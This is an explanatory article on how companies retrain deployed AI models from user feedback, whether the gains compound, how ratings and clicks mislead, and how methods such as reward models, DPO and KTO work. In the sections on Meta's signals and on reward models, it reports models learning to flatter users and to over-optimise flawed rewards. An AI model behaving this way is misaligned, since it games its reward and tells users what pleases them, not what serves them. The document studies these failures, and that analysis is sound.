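# Improving deployed AI models from user feedback, and whether the gains compound for the model's owner

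## How a deployed model learns from use, and what compounding means

A company that runs an AI model can record how people use it and train the next version on the record. Users rate answers, rephrase questions that went badly, keep or delete code the model wrote, and may or may not return the next day. Production feedback is any evidence of how well a model did in real use, whether users gave it on purpose or the company inferred it from their behaviour. A feedback loop is the repeated cycle of serving a model, collecting this feedback, retraining, testing and releasing. Business writers often call it a data flywheel. Coding assistants, shop software and social chatbots now use such loops. Some people who build or advise on these loops claim that they do more than improve a model steadily. They say that each gain makes the next one bigger, or that the company with the loop pulls away from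 its competitors.

### Why a correction does not reach the next user

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input text into an answer. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed once a company releases the model. If a user tells a chatbot that it has the wrong date for a meeting, its later replies in that conversation can get the date right because the correction is now part of the text the model processes before it answers. The weights have not changed, so another user who asks the same thing an hour later gets the same mistake. The first user also gets it in a new chat, unless the product saves notes on past conversations.

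*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) names three drawbacks of continuing to train a deployed model: it requires training infrastructure, it risks damaging old abilities, and every update needs a new round of evaluation and safety checks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) emphasizes the checks most. A released model accumulates a benchmark report, a review by people who try to make it misbehave, integration tests and, increasingly, outside approval. All of these apply to one exact set of model weights, so they no longer describe the model once further training changes those weights.

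Instead of changing a model's weights, a company can improve the instructions, stored examples and code around it. Engineers at Shopify, which sells software for online shops, describe how lessons from production first accumulate there while the model itself stays the same. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes memory systems for AI agents, tested a more automatic version. After each task, their agent wrote a short rule into an external memory that it could search later. On 97 simulated bank-customer tasks, telling the agent only whether it had succeeded or failed raised its success rate to 1.6 times that of the same model without the memory. When the agent also got the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the figure was 2.6 times. The test conditions were favourable, since the agent met the same tasks four times and the feedback was never wrong. But a memory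 built by one model also helped a different model, so a company that rents a model could keep this sort of gain when it switches supplier.

Changing the weights is another matter. It takes a model owner, meaning an organisation that holds a model's weights and can retrain them.

### One rejected edit, followed through the loop

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that can produce a new version of Composer about every five hours. Suppose a developer asks such an assistant to stop a program from crashing when a customer record has no date of birth. The assistant wraps the whole function in code that ignores every error. The developer rejects the edit and fixes the one faulty line by hand.

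The company needed a model to serve before any of this could happen. It probably took a base model, a general model already trained on an enormous amount of text and code, and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on material closer to the job. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that Composer 2.5 started from the same openly available checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The developer's request went to whichever checkpoint was live at that moment.

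Next the editor records the request, the edit and the rejection. A person or a program then has to interpret this record. A rejection might mean that the edit was wrong, or that the developer had changed plans. Cursor tracks, among other things, whether an edit survives in the code and whether the user follows up with a complaint. The interpretation produces a reward, a number that stands for how good the edit was.

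Training on rewards is reinforcement learning. The model produces varied outputs, each output earns a reward, and the training procedure shifts the weights so that outputs like the well-rewarded ones become more likely and outputs like the badly rewarded ones less so. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a small worked case from Tab, the Cursor feature that suggests a programmer's next change. Let an accepted suggestion earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above one in four. (The reward Cursor really uses is more complicated, and also depends on the size of the suggestion.)

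Our developer's rejection has very little effect by itself. Each Composer cycle uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, because the signal is so noisy that only large batches show progress. The batch produces a candidate checkpoint, which may well be worse than the old one in some unintended way. Cursor therefore runs a set of coding tests on it to look for significant regressions, and releases it if the results are good. If the developer asks for a similar fix that evening, the answer comes from a model with slightly different weights.

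Other companies follow the same sequence but change the middle steps. At Shopify, an AI judge, a language model that grades answers against written criteria, picks out the conversations that went badly. Other models diagnose the failure, the system replays the conversation with a hint, and successful replays become training material. This loop runs daily. Meta has used a slower loop for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main reward came from trained annotators who compared alternative replies, and that users' own reactions were secondary.

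### From clicks to language models

The idea is older than chatbots, since search engines have long used people's clicks to improve their rankings, and recommendation systems have learned from what people buy or watch. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) cites work on web search from 2004 as a precedent. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early conversational version, the "self-feeding chatbot". When the person seemed dissatisfied, the bot asked what it should have said, and the researchers periodically retrained it on the replies. Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public web page in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) called it an agent that "continually" learns, though a footnote explains that training would happen in successive large batches. Xu,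 Ju and colleagues then trained a successor on the conversations and ratings, and evaluators judged 94.4% of its responses good, against 85.3% for the original. The language-model loops that companies described in 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in scale and pace. Cursor needed only one and a half to two hours to roll out a Tab checkpoint and gather the data for the next step. By October 2026, firms well outside the AI industry had the means to try something similar. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) names Thomson Reuters, Cisco and Reddit among those customising open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, though not all of them necessarily train on user feedback.

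### Three meanings of compounding

People use "compounding" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Accumulation is the modest form of compounding, in which gains from successive cycles add up but don't make later gains larger. To show it, a company needs each release to beat the previous one in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. It should also compare the latest version directly with the first, because a release can undo an earlier gain and still win its own test. Nie and colleagues describe their own loop as small improvements that accumulate, and seven of their eight public releases raised engagement. They concede that model updates do not account for all of the growth in engagement over the period.

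Technical compounding means a gain in one cycle makes the gain in the next cycle larger. Growing gains alone don't prove this, because the team may also have bought more computing power or switched to a better base model. A clean test would collect the same amount of new feedback with the old model and the improved one, train both in the same way, and compare how much each gains.

Hancock and colleagues ran something close to this test in 2019. They trained two bots on 40,000 pieces of feedback each. The first bot's feedback all came from conversations with the original version. For the second, the researchers retrained the bot halfway through and collected the other 20,000 pieces from conversations with the improved version. The second bot was 0.4 percentage points more accurate at picking the right reply, a small but statistically significant difference. Compounding needs this kind of mechanism,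 in which a better model gets more useful feedback because the complaints concern the mistakes it still makes. But the effect was much too weak to produce growing gains. In the same series of experiments, the first 20,000 pieces of feedback added 4.7 points, the next 20,000 added 1.7, and the next 1.1. Deployment data also helped less when the bot started with more ordinary training data. All the deployment data together added 9.4 points to a bot with 20,000 starting examples and 1.6 points to one with 131,000.

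Competitive compounding occurs when a company's lead over rivals brings in more use and feedback, which widens the lead. Measurements of a single company's model cannot establish this, because it depends on whether the better model attracts users, whether their feedback noticeably improves it, and how fast competitors improve over the same period by any means. Competitive and technical compounding can each occur without the other. If every coding assistant improved at an accelerating rate, no company's lead would necessarily grow, while a company whose model improved by a steady amount each cycle could still pull further ahead of a rival that has no users to learn from.

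The first two are hard to tell apart. In a made-up example, three models start with a score of 100. The first gains 2 points each cycle, the second gains 2 percent of its current score each cycle, and the third gains 2 points in the first cycle and half as much in each cycle after that.

| After cycle | Fixed 2 points | 2 percent | Halving gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 102.0 | 102.0 |
| 2 | 104.0 | 104.0 | 103.0 |
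| 3 | 106.0 | 106.1 | 103.5 |
| 5 | 110.0 | 110.4 | 103.9 |
| 10 | 120.0 | 121.9 | 104.0 |

The third path is easy to recognize early because it can never pass 104, however long the loop runs. The first two are harder to tell apart. After five cycles they differ by 0.4 points, and the gap does not reach a full point until the eighth. Real measurements are rarely precise enough to detect such small differences. When Hancock and colleagues repeated the same training 20 times, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 points. Real gains are also uneven. Three of Meta's releases, versions 11, 12 and 14, raised the breadth of engagement by 4.47%, 0.05% and 8.8%, and either curve could be drawn through numbers like those. After 30 cycles the two paths would be at 160 and 181, far enough apart to distinguish, but few companies have published anything like 30 comparable cycles.

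Whether gains are growing also depends on how they are measured. A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so on that measure every model's improvement must eventually slow. But going from 98 to 99 percent halves the number of failures, which may be worth more to users than going from 60 to 70 percent. Anyone who claims that gains are growing should therefore specify the measure.

### The claim and its critics

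Shopify's engineers call their method "continual learning that compounds" because, they write, "Each cycle begins with a more capable model". They report that their agent, which answers merchants' questions about their own shops, has overtaken the frontier model it started from. But technical compounding requires each cycle to produce a larger gain than the last, and a more capable starting model does not guarantee that. The fixed-gain model in the table also begins each cycle more capable than before, yet its gains stay the same size. Gains may even shrink as the model improves, since a loop that learns from failures then has fewer to learn from.

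Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, comes closer to an argument. *Satya Nadella's Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)* (Feldstein, 2026) quotes an essay in which he writes of a company's learning loop that "unlike most assets, it compounds", because every improved workflow yields better training signal. This mechanism is real, and it produced the 0.4-point gain in 2019. But Nadella does not measure its effect, and Feldstein notes that Microsoft would benefit if companies built their own systems and AI models became a commodity.

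Kartik Hosanagar of the Wharton School argues that a product whose users continuously generate reward signals creates "compounding advantages that widen with scale", according to Knowledge at Wharton's partly AI-generated summary of a conference talk. In his view, having a lot of proprietary data is not enough. His example is BloombergGPT, a model trained on Bloomberg's financial data, which beat GPT-3 on finance tasks when it came out but was surpassed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within a year. This is good evidence that a one-off advantage fades, but not that a continuous one lasts. A sufficiently good new general model might also overtake a company that continuously improves its model from user feedback.

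Before the language-model boom, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright had already questioned how much of an advantage companies gain by learning from customer data. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, they observed that many executives and investors believe more customers bring more data, a better product and still more customers, until competitors drop out. They wrote, "More often than not, this assumption is wrong." They accept that this loop exists but dispute its strength, particularly in comparison with network effects, where a product such as a messaging service becomes more valuable to each user because others have joined. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge* quotes them as saying that loops of learning from data "are not as powerful or as enduring". They have since developed the argument in a formal model in *Data-enabled learning, network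 effects, and competitive advantage* (2023). They doubt that the loop gives a company a lead over its rivals, and they could be right even if its model improved by growing amounts with every cycle, because a competitor's model might be doing the same.

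## What user behaviour says about the quality of an answer

Users can reject an edit for more than one reason, and all production feedback is ambiguous in this way to some degree. A company that misreads this feedback will train its model in the wrong direction, however good the rest of the loop is.

### The signals and their other causes

Researchers call feedback explicit if users give it on purpose and implicit if a company infers it from users' behaviour. The table lists the main signals of both kinds.

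| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The user's stated opinion | Seconds or minutes later, if ever | Politeness, mood, or a verdict on the whole chat |
| Accepted or rejected suggestion | Whether it looked useful at first glance | Within seconds | Accepting it in order to rewrite it; typing on without reading it |
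| Edit that survives in the code | Whether the developer still wanted it later | Hours to weeks later | Nobody checked the code, or nobody works on it any more |
| Regenerated answer | A wish for a different answer | Within seconds | Curiosity, or a wish for several versions to choose from |
| Follow-up complaint | A fault that the user noticed | In the next message or soon after | An unclear request, or a change of mind |
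| Continued conversation | Interest in going on | Within minutes | A bad answer that needs fixing |
| Written correction | What was wrong, and often what would be right | In the next message or soon after | A mistaken user, or a purely personal preference |

Ratings are the most direct of these signals, but few people give them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers tested whether mouse and eye movements could make up for the missing ratings. Paid workers compared pairs of chatbot answers while a website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. From the text alone, a trained model picked the preferred answer about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. With the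 mouse and eye data, accuracy reached 64 percent. That figure may be too high, because the researchers chose the most useful features partly using the same comparisons on which they tested the model.

In coding, developers accept an agent's code before anyone has run it. Whether the code stays in the project takes longer to measure but should be a better sign of how useful it was. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. About 59 percent of the code the agents produced ended up in a commit, a saved change to the project. Developers deleted most of the rest.

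However, code can also survive because nobody looked at it closely. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, 65 percent of its output survived, compared with 56 percent where human and agent wrote the code together. But an automatic scanner found about 3.2 times as many new security vulnerabilities per committed line in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher survival rate could reflect either better output or less scrutiny, and the vulnerabilities suggest that less scrutiny is at least part of the explanation. A company that rewarded survival alone would have scored the less secure code higher.

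Survival also depends on whose changes count and how long the company waits before checking the code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) attributes 87.7 percent of later modifications of agent-written code to humans, or 83.7 percent if commits that name an agent as co-author count as the agent's. When an agent made the change, it was almost always the one that had written the code. One agent, Devin, tended to revise its own work soon after developers merged it, so a short waiting period makes agents' share of the changes look larger. A company that treats every changed line as a rejection will penalise an agent for revising its own code.

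Complaints are common even when the work goes well. Developers in the SWE-chat sessions corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in roughly 46 percent of turns, yet an AI judge gave 87.5 percent of the sessions at least 50 points out of 100 for success. Much of this pushback is probably how developers normally steer an agent through a long job. Still, complaints can reveal dissatisfaction that ratings hide. Ratings on eBay are often biased, so *Canary in the e-Commerce Coal Mine* (Masterov, Mayer and Tadelis) examines the messages that buyers sent to sellers after paying. It treats such a message as a sign that the buyer might be unhappy, especially if it contained words associated with a bad experience.

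Continued conversation can be a sign of a good or a bad answer, depending on the product. Meta's team counted a user as continuing if they replied within ten minutes, which makes sense for a chat character whose purpose is conversation. But someone asking an assistant a tax question may leave after a correct answer and keep writing after a wrong one.

### Silence, and who breaks it

Most users who get a bad answer may never show it. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model flagged a failure in 63 percent of them. In 79 percent of those failures, the user gave no visible sign of a problem.

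In 63 percent of the conversations the user sent only one message and had no opportunity to complain, which inflates the 79 percent figure. Among the longer conversations, about half of the failures were invisible, which is still a lot. Both figures also depend on an AI model's labels of what counted as a failure. A second model agreed with 94 percent of those labels on a sample, though two models can make the same mistakes. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the code and see it break. A company that counted complaints might therefore conclude that its model was worse at programming than at history, even if the only difference was that programmers noticed more of its mistakes.

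Silence is no proof of dislike either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express this in a short formula, using copying as the example:

*Y* = *Y\** × *T*

Here *Y\** is 1 if the user likes the answer, *T* is 1 if the user is inclined to act on that opinion, and *Y* is 1 if the user copies the answer; each is 0 otherwise. The user copies the answer only if *Y\** and *T* are both 1. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or liked it but had no reason to copy it. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a reply from a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it. A company that treats every uncopied answer as a failure would therefore train its model against casual chat, even when users like it.

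Uneven response rates can distort ratings enough to reverse the result. If 1 percent of 1,000 satisfied users and 10 percent of 200 dissatisfied users rate an answer, the company receives 10 positive and 20 negative ratings, which suggests 33 percent approval. In fact, 1,000 of the 1,200 users, or 83 percent, were satisfied.

If the company knew how likely each kind of user was to respond, it could correct for this by weighting each rating by the inverse of that probability. Each positive rating would count for 1/0.01 = 100 users and each negative one for 1/0.10 = 10. The 10 positive ratings would then represent 1,000 users and the 20 negative ones 200, which gives the correct 83 percent.

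But the company does not know these probabilities. Its log contains 10 positive ratings, 20 negative ratings and 1,170 people who did nothing. The same log would result if only 200 users were satisfied and 5 percent of them left a rating, while 1,000 were dissatisfied and 2 percent of them did. True approval would then be 17 percent. The company cannot tell from the log whether 83 or 17 percent is right. Sorting users by country or subject helps only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within each group are equally likely to respond, which is doubtful.

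Wang and colleagues try to estimate the missing probabilities by training one model to predict whether a user likes an answer and another to predict whether the user would act on it. They use both to work out what each silence probably meant, and prove that this removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the company observes only the product of the two probabilities. A 10 percent copy rate could mean that everyone likes the answer and a tenth of them copy it, or that a fifth like it and half of those copy it. The researchers tested the method on existing collections of rated answers and simulated who would respond, so they could check its results against the original ratings. A company has no such ratings to check against, but it could collect some by surveying a small random sample of users and following up until nearly all of them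 reply.

When a company compares two versions of its model, the bias sometimes cancels out enough to show which is better, but not always. If an update turns 100 of the 200 dissatisfied users into satisfied ones and the response rates stay the same, apparent approval rises from 33 to 52 percent while true approval rises from 83 to 92. The ratings overstate the gain, but they correctly show an improvement. Suppose instead that the update only makes the model friendlier, so that satisfied users rate 2 percent of the time. The company then receives 20 positive and 20 negative ratings, and apparent approval rises to 50 percent although users are no more satisfied than before.

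### The answers that users never saw

Even if every user responded honestly, they could react only to the answer they received. The log contains the request, the answer and the reaction, but not how the same person would have reacted to a shorter answer or a clarifying question. If a model always gives long answers, even a billion logged conversations cannot directly show whether users would prefer short ones.

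Varying answers at random helps show how they affect user behaviour. Suppose an assistant gives short answers to a randomly chosen 1,000 of 10,000 refund questions and long answers to the rest. Users complain about 6 percent of the long answers and 4 percent of the short ones. Because the lengths were assigned at random, the two groups of questions should be similar, so the complaint rates can be compared. If the model had chosen the lengths itself, it might have given short answers to the easier questions, and the lower complaint rate could have come from that instead.

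Inverse weighting works here because the company set the probability. Each short answer had a 10 percent chance of appearing, so each complaint about one counts ten times. This gives an estimate of 400 complaints if all 10,000 users had received short answers. The drawback is that some users get an answer the company expects to be worse. The company still learns nothing about options that had no chance of appearing.

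Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same request vary. But there are so many possible answers that a log rarely contains reactions to two different answers to exactly the same request. Companies therefore train a reward model on many past reactions or comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and use it to score answers that no user has seen. If the reactions were biased, the predictions will be too.

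Developers can also show users two answers side by side and ask which is better, but this can change who takes part and what they ask. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared WildChat with LMSYS, a collection from a website where visitors compare anonymous models. The LMSYS visitors had mostly come to test the models, and their conversations were shorter, with more odd cases and poorly defined tasks.

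### Four biases in Meta's signals

Meta had many user reactions to its chat characters, and Nie and colleagues used them to train models that predict from a conversation whether the user will continue, give a thumbs-up or react in some other way. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up largely agreed with the reward model that Meta had built from trained annotators' choices. But the team judged the predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning because of four biases.

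Delayed feedback biased the signal model. Users often left a useful clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the model favoured wordy answers over questions, even where asking first had led to the better answer.

Thumbs-ups also clustered at the end of conversations, when people and characters thanked each other and said good night. The signal model learned to favour flattery, which Nie and colleagues compare to the problem OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

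The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between types of task, such as romantic role-play and image generation. If 90 percent of ratings were positive in one and 50 percent in the other, a model could predict ratings fairly well just by recognising the task, without learning to tell a good picture from a bad one.

The signal models also relied too much on earlier turns. If the user had been happy for the past ten minutes, they gave the next reply a high score regardless of its quality.

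The team does not report how large each effect was, but all four are plausible wherever people rate single messages within a longer chat. Collecting more of the same data would not remove them. Another of Meta's experiments suggests that random errors are much less of a problem. Three annotators judged the same pairs of answers, and the team trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed and another on a randomly chosen annotator's verdict for every pair. On a test set of unanimous verdicts, the two were about equally accurate, at 70.9 and 71.0 percent. Individual annotators' mistakes can cancel out because they go in different directions. Thumbs-ups for saying good night all push the model the same way, so collecting more of them would only reinforce the effect. Meta used its predictions of whether users would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores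 when it selected example answers for training.

### What complaints can teach a model

Written complaints contain more information than clicks, since they often explain what was wrong. Liu and colleagues tested whether that content helps in training. They first labelled 109 conversations from LMSYS and WildChat by hand and found that more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Praise was rare, and some of it was for going along with requests that the model should have refused, so the researchers concentrated on complaints.

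They collected 20,000 conversations for each training run. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, then rewrote the answers that users had complained about. In one version it was given only the original request, and in the other it was also given the first answer and the complaint. The researchers trained two small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the rewritten answers. They then tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the results, and the scores below are averages over five training runs.

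| Source of complaints and model trained | Short questions, complaint hidden | Short questions, complaint shown | Long questions, complaint hidden | Long questions, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

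Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped on the short questions in three cases out of four, but hurt on the long questions every time, once by almost 20 points. Knowing which answers had drawn complaints didn't help on the long questions either, since rewriting answers to randomly chosen requests worked at least as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long questions already contained clear instructions, and that learning from complaints may have taught the models to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the instructions.

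The experiment mainly tests the value of complaints found by an automatic system, rather than of complaints in general. In full conversations, the detector caught only 36 percent of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Much of the improvement over the untrained models also came from distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Mistral's score on the long questions rose from −19 to 49 after it was trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random LMSYS requests, without using any complaints.

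Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the graders. They took answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had a model insert an error into each, using four different methods, such as reversing a condition in a program. The same model wrote a complaint that explained how to fix the error. That model and a smaller one then revised the faulty answers, with or without the complaint. The experiment involved no training.

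The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86.3 percent of the planted errors without the complaint and 95.6 percent with it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, gained more than 30 percentage points. Being told only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, gave each model about a third of the benefit of a full explanation. In a repeat of the test with 1,000 real complaints, the share resolved rose from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller.

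Next, an AI judge compared the two revisions of each answer without seeing the complaint. For the larger model's revisions of the planted errors, the judge chose the version written without the complaint 38 percent of the time and the version written with it 27 percent, with the rest ties. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at cases where the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem and the other did not. The judge chose the corrected answer in only 55 percent of those cases, and in 34 percent when the complaints were real.

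The 55 percent is the more trustworthy of these two figures. Another AI judge decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its verdicts on the planted errors matched a human's well, with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the real complaints kappa was only 0.24, so some of the supposed fixes may not have been fixes.

The paper's explanation is that models have trouble judging what they cannot fix. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the corrected answer 88 percent of the time for errors it could fix unaided, and 72 percent of the time for errors it could fix only when given a complaint. This is good evidence that users notice some things that models tend to miss. It does not establish the title's claim that models cannot detect them, since 72 percent is well above chance and the larger model fixed most of the planted errors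 without help.

Both papers find that automatic graders often rate answers higher when they were written without the user's complaint. When Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare GPT-4o-mini's two rewrites of the LMSYS answers, the one informed by the complaint won only 19 percent of the time, or 48 percent if the reward model was also given the complaint. They took this as a sign that feedback does not always help, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues take the same pattern as a sign that the graders miss real corrections. This second explanation fits the direct comparisons, but it fits the results for the trained models less well, because GPT-4 graded both the short and the long questions and gave the models trained on complaints mostly higher marks on one set and lower marks on the other.

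The two studies also measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it was about. Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints improve answers to other people's questions, which a feedback loop requires. Personal preferences may account for part of the gap. Don-Yehiya's team filtered for complaints relevant to everyone who might ask the same question, and only 48 percent of real complaints passed. In their example of a complaint that would not pass, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Liu's team did not filter out such requests, and a model that learned from them might start giving vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them.

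## How feedback is turned into new model weights

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a two-sentence email to find out when a supplier will deliver order 4417. The assistant writes five sentences, starting with "Hey there!" The user replies, "I asked for two sentences. Make it more formal, too." The log now contains a request, a poor answer and a correction, but not the good answer that the simplest training methods need. Several methods work around this gap, but most discard part of the exchange.

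All of these training methods change the probabilities a model gives to answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Each method defines a loss, a number that falls as the model does better on the training examples. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

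### Copying good answers

Supervised training uses a request and a good answer for the model to copy. Each token of the answer adds −log *p* to the loss (all logarithms here are natural), where *p* is the probability the model gave that token after seeing the request and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 50 percent adds 0.69, and one with 90 percent adds 0.11. For the email, someone first has to supply a good version, which the model can often write itself if the company shows it the user's correction and asks for a rewrite. The training example then consists of the original request and the rewritten email. It excludes the "Hey there!" version and the user's correction, so the model gets no direct signal to avoid its original mistake.

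Training a model on logged answers without correcting them can make it much worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the uncorrected answers in WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain feedback. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares its answers with those of a reference model, fell from 37.9 to 18.9 percent. Some of the logged answers came from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

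A company could train its model only on answers that users accepted, but it must then recognise acceptance correctly. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, let a very small model shop in a simulated online store and trained it every night on the day's successful attempts. When the true outcome determined which attempts counted as successes, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. In another version, a second model judged success from simulated users' reactions. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because the judge had counted one to three failed attempts as successes, after the user had said something like "thank you so much for trying". The shopping model had bought nothing in those attempts, and after training on them it almost stopped buying. Kongsilp then rebuilt the judge so that it first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict,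 and four of the next five runs stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks. A few such mistakes would probably not make a large model trained on large batches collapse, but supervised training always makes a model more likely to reproduce whatever is in the batch.

Rejection sampling generates several answers to a request and trains the model to copy the best one. Nie and colleagues take a request from recent traffic, have a model produce a number of answers, and score each with a reward model. If the best score passes a threshold, that answer becomes a supervised training example. Otherwise, they drop the request. Four new versions of our email might score 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.8, they would add the second to the training set and discard the other three. The user's correction has no effect on this step unless the reward model is given it. The models Meta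 used to generate answers included versions with 405 billion weights, but it served users only models with 70 billion, so this step was partly distillation from a larger model.

### Comparing a good answer with a bad one

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same request. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer one answer to the other:

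P(good beats poor) = σ(*r*(good) − *r*(poor)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*)

The loss is −log of this probability. If the reward model gives the rewritten email a score of 2 and the original 1, the predicted probability is 73 percent and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the probability is 27 percent and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the rewritten email's score relative to the original's. Our exchange provides such a pair only once someone has written the better email. Even then, the pair doesn't show whether the rewrite was preferred for its length or its tone, and separating the two takes many other pairs.

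The loss uses only differences in score between answers to the same request, so scores for different requests are not on a common scale. Nie and colleagues tried to find the requests their model handled badly by looking for low average scores, but this was unreliable because the scores often reflected things like conversation length.

A company can now train its chat model to produce answers that score well. But the reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a chat model that maximises its score may stop writing grammatical text, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, point out. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving far from a reference model, usually the version from which this round of training started. Training then maximises

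average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

The KL divergence is the average of log(*p*/*p*₀) over the answers the new model gives, where *p* is the new model's probability of giving an answer and *p*₀ is the reference model's. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the new model often gives answers that the reference model almost never gave. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

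In the best compromise, *p* is exactly proportional to *p*₀ × e^(reward/β). Suppose the reference model writes a long email 80 percent of the time and a good short one 20 percent, and the long email has a reward of 0 and the short one a reward of 1. With β = 1, the short email's share rises to 40 percent. With β = 0.5 it reaches 65 percent, and with β = 0.1 it is above 99.9 percent. A small β therefore lets the chat model move far from the reference model to get a higher reward, even where the reward model is wrong.

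*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, known as DPO, that does without a separate reward model. If the best probabilities follow from the rewards, the rewards can also be calculated from the probabilities. Rearranging the solution gives a reward of β log(*p*/*p*₀) plus a constant that depends only on the request. In a comparison of two answers to the same request, the constant cancels, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

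−log σ(β log(*p*/*p*₀ of the good answer) − β log(*p*/*p*₀ of the poor answer))

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the rewritten email and halves that of the original, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the penalty for moving away from the reference model is built in, because that model appears in the formula. Unlike supervised training, DPO uses the poor answer as well as the good one. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it also falls if both emails become less likely, as long as the original's probability falls by a larger factor.

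Most production feedback doesn't come in pairs, since a thumbs-down belongs to one answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO for this case, borrowing from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky the idea that people judge gains and losses from a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a compact version. Let *r* = log(*p*/*p*₀) for the rated answer, and let *z* be the reference point, which reflects how far the model has moved overall. The value of an example is

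λ_D × σ(β(*r* − *z*)) for a good answer, and λ_U × σ(β(*z* − *r*)) for a bad one

and the loss is the weight, λ_D or λ_U, minus this value. Training raises good answers above the reference point and pushes bad ones below it, with less and less force as they move away. A thumbs-down on the long email is enough for a training example. If thumbs-up are ten times as common, the company can increase λ_U to compensate, although this does nothing about the bias in who leaves ratings. KTO cannot use the words of the correction.

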